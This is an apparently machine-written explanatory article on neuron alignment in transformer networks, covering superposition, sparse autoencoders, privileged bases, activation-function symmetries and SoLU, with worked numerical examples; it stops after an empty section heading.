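# Neuron alignment of learned feature directions: effective dimensionality and the privileged basis

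## Neurons, feature directions and the question of alignment

Neuron alignment is the degree to which a direction that represents some property of a neural network's input lies along a single neuron. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes. Researchers in that field write the state of a layer as a list of numbers, one per neuron, and look for directions in the space of these lists that track something recognisable, such as French text or the name of a person. Some of these directions lie along one neuron, so that neuron's value is enough to track the property, while others are spread over several neurons or hundreds.

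If most feature directions ran along single neurons, researchers could interpret a network largely by labelling its neurons one at a time. Many have assumed that they don't, and have trained auxiliary networks, at some expense, to find directions that don't align with single neurons. The question is still open, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as those auxiliary networks do.

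### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each token, and revises that vector layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another.

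Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward") work on each token separately, and they contain the neurons. Write r for the residual stream at one token. The layer first multiplies r by a matrix W_in, the up-projection, which yields one number per neuron, typically four times as many numbers as r has. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each of those numbers by itself. The result is the activation vector x, and each coordinate of x is one neuron's activation. A second matrix W_out, the down-projection, maps x back to the size of r, and the layer adds the outcome to the stream. Leaving out constant terms:

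x = σ(W_in r), and the new stream is r + W_out x.

For example, let r = (2, −1), and let three neurons have input weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The up-projection gives 2, −1 and 1. ReLU (rectified linear unit), the simplest common nonlinearity, replaces each value z with max(0, z), so the activation vector is (2, 0, 1). If the neurons' output weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the layer adds 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (1, 1), and the stream becomes (3, 0).

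Many language models use a smoother function, GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It returns z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. On the three inputs above it gives about 1.95, −0.16 and 0.84. For most purposes a GELU neuron is a ReLU neuron with a rounded corner. Newer models often have gated layers such as SwiGLU, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A gated layer has two up-projections, applies a nonlinearity to one and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. This still produces one number per neuron, so the notion of a neuron carries over.

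### Features as directions

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the third, which they concede is slightly circular. That definition also builds neuron alignment into the idea of a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) avoid this by defining features without reference to neurons, as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors.

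Under either definition, researchers usually assume linearity, meaning that each feature has a direction in activation space and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. But Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line. For those features, the question of alignment has to be restated before it can be answered.

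The table illustrates the question of alignment for a feature that has a direction. It lists the activations of a layer's three neurons for each of four possible directions, all of length one, when the feature is present at strength 6 and no other feature is active.

| Feature direction | Activations at strength 6 | Share of squared length on the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 6, 0, 0 | 100% |
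| (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 5.76, 1.68, 0 | 92% |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 4.24, 4.24, 0 | 50% |
| (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 3.46, 3.46, 3.46 | 33% |

Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned only if every feature direction has exactly one non-zero weight, and partially basis-aligned if every direction has few. The feature in the second row fails the strict test, although hardly anyone would describe it as spread out. Directions estimated from real networks almost never contain exact zeros, so in practice alignment is a matter of degree and we need a way to measure it.

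### More features than neurons

Three neurons have only three axes, so a fourth feature must either share an axis with another feature, in which case the activations don't show which of the two is present, or point off the axes. (In general, it could also point backwards along an occupied axis, but a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative.) The superposition hypothesis is that this happens on a large scale in trained networks, which represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions.

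Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with colour. Two neurons could represent red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), but this leaves no axis for green. All three colours fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Only red then lies on an axis. Green has a quarter of its squared length on the first neuron and three quarters on the second.

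Superposition causes interference between features. The natural way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. Pure red at strength 1 then scores 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue. Applying a ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which makes the reading exact. The reading fails when too many features are active at once. Equal amounts of all three colours add up to the zero vector, which also represents no colour, so no method could distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present on any given input.

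Rearranging the directions cannot remove the overlap. For d directions of length one in a space of n neurons, the squared dot products, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, total at least d(d − n)/n. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates this classical bound. The three colours meet it exactly, since six ordered pairs at 1/4 each make 1.5, and 3·(3 − 2)/2 is also 1.5. If small overlaps are acceptable, though, high-dimensional spaces have room for many more directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the number of directions that can fit with all their pairwise dot products below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

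Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all five features were always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five as a pentagon.

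That hidden layer had no nonlinearity. In a variant with ten features and five hidden neurons, each with a ReLU, the outcome again changed with sparsity. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were present roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the other two. At 4 per cent and below, every feature occupied a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

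Even in superposition, each feature can be confined to two neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons has more than two million pairs, so it could hold a thousand times more features than neurons this way. Two such features have a dot product of 1/2 if they share a neuron and 0 otherwise, and the squared dot product averaged over all pairs of features is about 1/2,048. Random directions, which are spread over all the neurons, give the same average. The total interference is therefore similar, but a concentrated feature interferes strongly with a small fraction of the others, while a spread-out feature interferes weakly with nearly all of them. Superposition forces feature directions off the neuron axes, but the numbers of features and neurons don't determine how far.

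### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the experimenter knows the features. In a language model nobody does, and the directions have to come from the activations themselves. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Their starting point is the decomposition

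x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

in which b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction of length one, and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i on the input at hand. The encoder computes the strengths. It subtracts b from x, takes the dot product with a separate vector for each feature, adds a learned offset and applies a ReLU, so that most strengths come out as zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its d_i and adds everything up.

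Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Without the penalty, a dictionary larger than the number of neurons could rebuild the activations in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The fixed length of d_i closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink all the strengths, lengthen the directions to match, and escape the penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one of 4,096 most closely.

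Each feature has two vectors over the same neurons, and they can differ in how closely they align with single neurons. Take two neurons and two features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first feature lies wholly on neuron 1, but reading that neuron alone does not recover the feature's strength, because the second feature also contributes 0.6 of its own strength there. The vector (1, −0.75) cancels this contribution, so detecting the first feature cleanly requires both neurons.

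*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, which repeated the experiment on a small GELU model, describes the encoder vector as a direction for detecting a feature and the decoder vector as a direction for representing it. The two vectors had a median cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length one) of only 0.5 in that replication. Studies of neuron alignment usually measure the decoder vector, on the grounds that it is the better estimate of what the feature adds to the activations, while the encoder vector also reflects neighbouring features. The decoder vector is still an estimate, and its shape may depend partly on the autoencoder as well as on the model.

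### Single-meaning neurons, aligned features and special axes

Discussions of neuron alignment often conflate three properties: a neuron responding to only one thing, a feature lying on a single neuron, and the neuron axes being special. A network can have any one of these without the other two, with one qualification about the axes.

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single property of the input and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is natural to infer that none of the features behind such a neuron is aligned with it, and the inference is wrong. Suppose a layer of three neurons represents three features with these weights:

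| | French text | Legal text | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Alignment is a property of a feature's column, whereas having a single meaning is a property of a neuron's row. The French feature is perfectly aligned because it lies entirely on neuron 1, but neuron 1 has more than one meaning because it also fires for legal text. Neuron 2 fires only for legal text, yet the legal feature is not perfectly aligned because 36 per cent of its squared length is on another neuron. The two properties coincide only for computer code. A survey of neurons and a survey of features can therefore give quite different impressions of the same layer and both be correct.

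A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features aligned with the axes of a two-neuron layer and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere and reversing the rotation fully recovers them. They also describe work on networks with more neurons than they needed, in which random initial weights happened to place several features on the same neuron and training did not separate them.

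Bricken and colleagues add a case in which the training objective favours a neuron with two meanings, even without overlapping feature directions. In their example, one on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally likely situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the average loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

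Whether the axes are special depends on the architecture and the training process, and researchers can study this before they have found any features. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that when two linear maps are applied in a row with nothing between them, rotating the intermediate vector and undoing the rotation in the second matrix leaves the output unchanged. Any feature could then be moved onto or off an axis without affecting the output, so its alignment would be arbitrary. The elementwise nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this, and such a layer is said to have a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so its axes are arbitrary in theory, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses evidence that they are not arbitrary in practice.

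Features can align with arbitrary axes by chance, but alignment is informative only where the axes are special. Even special axes do not guarantee alignment; Elhage, Hume and colleagues say only that they give features an incentive to line up. Much of the reasoning in the field depends on how strong that incentive is. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which searched language models for neurons tied to particular properties, argues that features spread over several neurons are a sign of superposition. It states openly that this argument assumes the model would have put those features on single neurons if it had had enough neurons.

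## What makes a basis privileged

The case for neuron alignment starts with the elementwise nonlinearity, which privileges the neuron axes because the next layer's weights cannot undo a rotation of the activation vector.

### Rotating a hidden layer

In a linear network the weights can always absorb the rotation. Suppose the first layer computes W₁x and the second multiplies the result by W₂. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, for any rotation R, gives the output

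W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x,

exactly as before. Yet a 45-degree rotation moves a feature from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and cuts its largest share of squared length from 100 to 50 per cent. Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that any invertible matrix works as well as a rotation, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes that resist this treatment. Alignment in a linear layer can therefore only reflect chance or the training process. An optimiser such as Adam, which scales the updates of each coordinate separately, is one candidate for the special axes of the residual stream.

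With a ReLU between the two layers, the hidden vector is σ(z), where z = W₁x. Cancelling the rotation as before would require σ(Rz) to equal Rσ(z). If z = (1, −1) and R rotates vectors 45 degrees anticlockwise, rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). The two results differ in both direction and length.

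No matrix B satisfies σ(Rz) = Bσ(z) for every z, and two inputs are enough to prove it. The ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0), so Bσ(z) is the same for both. But σ(Rz) is (1.41, 0) for the first input and (0.71, 0.71) for the second, so B can't match both.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified the linear transformations that are symmetries of several nonlinearities. They count an invertible matrix A as a symmetry of a nonlinearity σ if some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z, since the next layer can then cancel B.

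| Nonlinearity | Transformations that the next layer can cancel |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid | Reordering the neurons |
| Gaussian bump, exp(−z²/2) | Reordering the neurons and flipping signs |
| Power, z^d with d above 1 | Reordering the neurons and multiplying each by any non-zero number |

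For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse result. If each of these symmetries maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then every ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in either the positive or negative direction. The symmetries of a ReLU layer are therefore enough to determine where its neuron axes lie.

ReLU neurons can be rescaled without changing the network's function, so a feature's degree of partial alignment depends partly on arbitrary scales. For a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the first neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but moves the feature's direction to (6, 0.8), or (0.99, 0.13) after scaling to length one. The largest share of its squared length on any one neuron rises from 64 to 98 per cent. Perfect alignment is still well defined in a ReLU layer, because a feature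 that lies exactly on an axis stays there under rescaling. GELU neurons can't be rescaled this way, because doubling an input of 1 before the function gives 1.95, while doubling the output afterwards gives 1.68.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a five-layer image classifier. They transformed the weights that feed one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). Random reordering with positive rescaling reduced accuracy far less than random rotation did. As the theory predicts, the later layers could largely adapt to reordering and rescaling but not to rotation.

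### From special axes to aligned features

In Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, the "privileged basis hypothesis" is the claim that elementwise nonlinearities encourage independent features to align with individual neurons. That is a much stronger claim than the failure of the rotation trick. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. With an elementwise nonlinearity, the function a network computes depends on how its features lie relative to the neurons.
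2. Some arrangements of the features therefore give a lower loss than others.
3. The loss is lowest when each feature has a neuron to itself.
4. Training finds arrangements with a low loss.

The algebra above establishes the first premise. The second is nearly as safe, because two networks that compute different functions rarely have exactly the same loss. The fourth is a common working assumption about gradient descent. The third takes the argument from "the axes differ from other directions" to "features will lie on the axes", and nothing before it supports that step.

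The third premise needs separate support, because symmetry alone can also single out directions other than the neuron axes. Reordering the neurons of a sigmoid layer preserves both the set of axes and the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which weights every neuron equally. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, allows sign flips as well as reordering. These symmetries preserve the set of axes and the set of full diagonals, (±1, ±1, …, ±1). A layer whose features all lay on diagonals would therefore be as consistent with the symmetry as one whose features lay on neurons, even though it would be as far from neuron alignment as possible.

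One possible reason for features to align with neurons is that each neuron applies its nonlinearity to a single number. If the network has to compute a nonlinear function of one feature, regardless of the others, the direct way is to feed that feature alone into a neuron. This would favour alignment in layers that compute such functions, although the network can also use the nonlinearity on a feature spread across several neurons.

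Another candidate comes from neuroscience and is supported by a proof. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) start from the facts that biological neurons cannot have negative firing rates and that their activity uses energy. They consider a layer whose activations are a linear function of several independent factors, each with mean zero and ranging from −a to a. Every neuron then needs a constant offset large enough to keep its activation nonnegative.

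Suppose a neuron carries 0.8 times the first factor minus 0.6 times the second. The two contributions can be as low as −0.8a and −0.6a at the same time, so the offset has to be 1.4a. A neuron that carries only the first factor, at full strength, has the same variance (0.8² + 0.6² = 1) but needs an offset of only a. Mean squared activation, used here as the measure of energy, equals the variance plus the squared offset. For uniformly distributed factors the variance is a²/3, so the energy is 2.29a² for the mixed neuron and 1.33a² for the pure one. By the theorem, among all such layers with the same total variance, those with the lowest energy contain no neuron that responds to more than one factor.

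A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. Whittington and colleagues later corrected it by adding assumptions. They also trained small networks on mixtures of six factors. Each factor got its own neurons only when training combined all three of nonnegative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. Sparsity penalties did not produce the effect.

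This argument supports something close to the third premise, but it has two gaps. The second theorem assumes at least as many neurons as factors, which excludes superposition. The result also concerns neurons having a single meaning, which is weaker than features lying on single neurons. As Whittington and colleagues point out, four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity, use the same energy as the original. A feature stored that way has only a quarter of its squared length on any one neuron, even though all four neurons respond only to that feature. It is also unclear how far the conditions apply to language models. ReLU activations are nonnegative and GELU activations nearly so, and training commonly penalises large weights, but it rarely penalises activations.

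### Adding, moving and removing the special axes

If a nonlinearity causes alignment, adding one should produce alignment, and moving the axes it acts along should move the features. Researchers have tried both, mostly in small networks.

The simplest case of adding a nonlinearity is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which has ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons. Its features did align with single neurons or small sets of them. But the task was only to reproduce the input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. When the model had a bias term, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the experimenters had to leave the bias out. The alignment in this model comes from a constraint that training bypasses when a bias is available, so it is poor evidence about layers that use their nonlinearity.

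To correct for this, Elhage and colleagues trained a second model to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained model implemented this formula with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. They then used 100 features of declining importance and only 40 neurons. When each feature was present at least 30 per cent of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10 per cent, a few neurons began to mix features slightly, and at 0.1 per cent, all of them mixed many. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to keep serving a single feature. So single-feature neurons do appear in this model, where the task needs the nonlinearity, but they become less common as features get rarer.

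Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, moved the axes. Ordinary tanh acts on each neuron's value separately. Bird's version acts along any chosen set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ instead:

σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ.

This is the ordinary function if the bᵢ are the neuron axes; otherwise, the special directions no longer coincide with the neurons. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The initialisation and the optimiser treated all directions alike. In the main experiment, no activation function came before the layer under study, so the function's output range could not have directly imposed any structure on the activations.

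To find that structure, Bird swept a cone through the plane spanned by each pair of special directions and recorded the fraction of activation vectors inside it at every angle. The cone's half-width was about 26 degrees in the main experiment. Before training, the fraction was low at all angles. After training, it peaked at the special directions, and in some planes the peaks contained around 90 per cent of the data. In a control experiment, sweeps based on random directions found no structure and sweeps based on the neuron axes found only a small irregular bump, so the activations had aligned with the nonlinearity's special directions rather than with the neurons.

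Bird also built activation functions with n + 1 evenly spaced special directions in n dimensions. With these, activations gathered on the special directions in larger networks, but in the gaps between them in small networks. Bird suggests that capacity may play a part. With ordinary tanh, a layer of n neurons has 2n positions on the axes, counting both signs, but 2ⁿ on the diagonals. For ten neurons that is 20 against 1,024, though using the diagonals brings more interference. The special directions organised the activations in both the small and larger networks, but the activations aligned with them only in the larger ones.

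Removing the special directions altogether is a cleaner test still. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that shrinks the whole vector according to its length and keeps its direction:

σ(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

This function commutes with every rotation. It agrees with ordinary tanh on the neuron axes, so both turn (3, 0) into (0.995, 0). They differ off the axes, where ordinary tanh turns (3, 3) into (0.995, 0.995) and this function turns it into (0.71, 0.71). Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on object images. The autoencoders were otherwise identical, and each had a layer of 18 neurons. With ordinary tanh, the activations collected into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals, and one network used only diagonals. With the other function, they stayed smoothly spread, apart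 from some looser clusters that did not follow the axes. Leaky ReLU and a counterpart that commutes with rotations gave a similar contrast.

Together these experiments are good evidence that elementwise functions cause activations to organise around the axes along which they act. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and treats the individual neuron as a product of the chosen functions rather than something inherent in the activation space. The evidence about features is less direct. Bird measured where the activation vectors of whole images lie, and each vector may combine many features. If several features are active at once, each can align with its own neuron while their sum lies on a diagonal. The networks were also tiny and trained only on reconstruction.

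Godfrey and colleagues randomly rotated the basis of a layer in larger image classifiers and counted how many of the resulting directions matched a visual concept that people had labelled. In a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU at the point of measurement privileges the neuron basis, fewer directions matched after rotation. Rotation made no such difference in a modified ResNet-50 or in ConvNeXt, neither of which had an activation function at that point.

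### Favouring neurons in a language model

Researchers at Anthropic tried to strengthen the incentive in full-sized language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function they called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

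The shares add up to one, so a neuron with a large input suppresses the others. For example, the input (4, 0, 0, 0), which lies on one neuron, comes out as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) also has length 4 but is spread evenly over four neurons, and it comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature spread out in this way loses most of its strength. Unlike ReLU and GELU, this function therefore gives a direct reason for the third premise.

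With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard size. With the LayerNorm, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters matched ordinary ones.

To test whether neurons had become easier to understand, members of the team judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading the text that activated it most strongly, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons passed. At 64 layers the figures were closer, at 33 and 42 per cent. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm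 but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the activation function was not responsible for the whole gain.

LayerNorm also undermines the mechanism. It returns the same result for a vector and for any positive multiple of it, so it restores the size of a spread-out feature that SoLU has just shrunk, provided that no stronger feature is active at the same time. The algebra is even less favourable. Because the softmax denominator is the same for every neuron, LayerNorm cancels it:

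LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

For later layers, the competition between neurons is equivalent to applying x · exp(x) to each neuron and then normalising. Elhage and colleagues suspected that spread-out features were passing through as small activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, covered only one neuron and was not blinded, but the result is consistent with the recovery in performance.

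Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does the rest of the time. The measure also tests whether each neuron has a single meaning, but a feature can be spread over several such neurons. The SoLU work is therefore good evidence that an architecture can change how neurons look, but weak evidence that it moved most features onto neurons. The initial drop in performance may be more informative, because it suggests that making features harder to spread across neurons removed something the models had been using.

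Pressure on the weights can have a similar effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights held at zero. A rotation generally turns a matrix with many zeros into one with almost none, so this constraint privileges the axes independently of the activation function. In the circuits for particular tasks, neurons often corresponded to simple concepts, such as how deeply a list is nested. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. As with SoLU, the neurons became easier to interpret after the designers added a pressure that standard training lacks.

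### Why privilege does not guarantee alignment

The most familiar obstacle to alignment is the number of features. In the absolute-value model, the nonlinearity was useful at every level of sparsity, but the neurons still mixed features once the features became rare enough. Elhage and colleagues write in the SoLU paper that the nonlinearity creates an incentive to align features with neurons, but that a large enough gain from representing extra features will outweigh it.

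Godfrey and colleagues found indirect signs of the same limit. If training always gave each feature its own neuron and all networks learned the same features, two networks trained from different random starting points would have the same neurons, apart from their order and scale. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling at the join. At most layers the hybrid lost surprisingly little accuracy, less than about 10 per cent. An unrestricted linear map still did clearly better, so the neurons of the two networks did not match one to one. Features spread across several neurons would explain this, but so would differences in what the two networks had learned.

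Mixing features in one neuron can lower the training loss even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues describe an on-off neuron that helps to predict one of four equally likely tokens. The loss is lower when the neuron fires for two situations, A and B, than when it fires for A alone. An on-off signal conveys the most information when it is on half the time, so a neuron devoted to one rare feature conveys little because it is nearly always off.

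Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. The researchers concluded that no architecture would make every neuron in a language model respond to only one thing.

The result depends on the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Suppose the same four-way example is scored by squared error instead, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. A neuron that fires for A alone then gives an average error of ¾ · ⅔ = ½, and one that fires for A and B also gives ½. Mixing no longer has an advantage, and if errors on A count for more than the others, the single-purpose neuron does better. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models on squared error, so those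 models may overstate how readily a language model would dedicate neurons to features.

The example refutes the expectation that a privileged basis will assign each feature its own neuron, not the claim about directions. A layer with one neuron has only one axis, and features A and B both align perfectly with it. Because the refuted expectation is the third premise of the argument for alignment, the example removes a reason to expect aligned features, but it does not show that features spread across neurons.

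### Sign patterns and linear regions

Two other accounts start from the same nonlinearity and draw different conclusions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) consider which neurons are active together. The inputs to two ReLU neurons can have four sign patterns. If both inputs are positive, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and if both are negative, it sets them to zero. If only one is positive, the ReLU maps them onto a single axis, so one neuron alone has to represent all the inputs with that pattern. Three neurons have eight sign patterns, three of which are each mapped onto a single axis and three onto a plane shared by two neurons.

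On this account, a neuron should be easier to interpret the more often it is active while others are inactive. Alignment then depends on the particular neuron and on the data, whereas the symmetry argument treats all neurons in a layer alike. Klindt and colleagues tested the prediction in an image classifier. They scored each neuron by the similarity among the images that activated it most strongly, and neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer scored lower. This correlation supports the account but does not establish the cause. The mechanism also matters in a wide layer only if the data are very uneven, because even with ten neurons, only 10 of the 1,024 sign patterns leave exactly one neuron active. In the image classifier, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than the neurons, so the neuron axes were not the best available units even where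 a ReLU privileged them.

Black and colleagues question whether directions are the right units. Each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary, and is on on one side and off on the other. Together, a network's neurons cut the space into a vast number of flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope no neuron switches on or off, so the network is linear apart from constant terms. Black and colleagues propose polytopes, or groups of neighbouring ones, as the basic units of description.

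This view also explains why the toy model could avoid the effect of its ReLU. Its positive biases kept the activations in the region where all the neurons were on. In that region, ReLU(Rz) equals R·ReLU(z) as long as the rotation R is small enough to keep every coordinate positive. A ReLU layer thus privileges its axes only to the extent that its inputs cross the boundaries between regions, so two layers with the same architecture can privilege their axes to different degrees.

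Boundaries also complicate the idea of a feature direction, because the meaning of an activation vector can depend on its length as well as its direction. Lengthening the vector can do more than strengthen the same feature. It can push later neurons past their thresholds, which moves the vector into a different region. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

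## How a feature spread over many neurons can still use the nonlinearity

Sparse autoencoders trained on MLP layers mostly find features that are spread over many neurons. A natural objection is that the layer's real computation would have to happen in features that lie on one or a few neurons. An MLP layer can make new information available to a linear readout only through its nonlinearity. If a vector p recovers some property after a linear map A, then Aᵀp recovers it before the map, because p·(Ax) = (Aᵀp)·x. But a feature spread over a hundred neurons changes each of them only slightly, and any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so the layer would act on the feature almost linearly.

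Hoagy Cunningham found this argument troubling while working on an early paper about sparse autoencoders, but later rejected it in *Some additional SAE thoughts*. The reply depends on how much stronger a feature spread over many neurons must be before the neurons' curvature matters again.

### One neuron against a hundred

Cunningham's example is a layer of 100 GELU neurons with two feature directions, (1, 0, …, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), both of length 1. An input of strength x along direction f passes through GELU at every neuron, and reading the result along direction g gives the response y = g·GELU(xf). Either feature direction can be used for f and for g, which gives four cases.

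| Input direction | Readout direction | Response | At x = 1 | At x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | One neuron | GELU(x) | 0.841 | −0.159 |
| One neuron | All 100 | 0.1 · GELU(x) | 0.084 | −0.016 |
| All 100 | One neuron | GELU(0.1x) | 0.054 | −0.046 |
| All 100 | All 100 | 10 · GELU(0.1x) | 0.540 | −0.460 |

A linear response would give equal and opposite values in the last two columns. The first two rows are far from this, and the last two are close to it. The last row has the same input and readout direction, as the first does, yet the layer does little more than halve the feature, so the objection holds so far.

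For an even spread over n neurons, each neuron receives x/√n and contributes to the readout with weight 1/√n. Adding up the n equal contributions gives

y = n · (1/√n) · GELU(x/√n) = √n · GELU(x/√n).

Near zero, GELU(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/√(2π). Substituting x/√n for z gives

y ≈ x/2 + x²/√(2πn).

The linear term is the same for any number of neurons n, while the curved term shrinks as 1/√n. With a hundred neurons, the curved term is a tenth as large as with one.

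If the input is √n times stronger, the response becomes √n · GELU(x), which is the single-neuron response multiplied by √n. With 100 neurons, strengths of 10 and −10 give 8.41 and −1.59, ten times the values in the first row of the table. Each neuron now receives an input of x, so all 100 perform the same calculation that the aligned neuron did alone. A readout with weights of 1/n would average their outputs and return GELU(x).

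The squared weights of a direction of length one sum to 1, so a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons gives each one a tenth of the push and must be ten times as strong to compensate. For n neurons, the required factor is √n. Cunningham's original intuition implicitly put it at n, which would be right if the weights themselves had to sum to 1. A feature ten times as strong can share a layer with a few others, but one a hundred times as strong would drown them out, because even a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it would have a reading of 10.

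### Kinks, thresholds and blur

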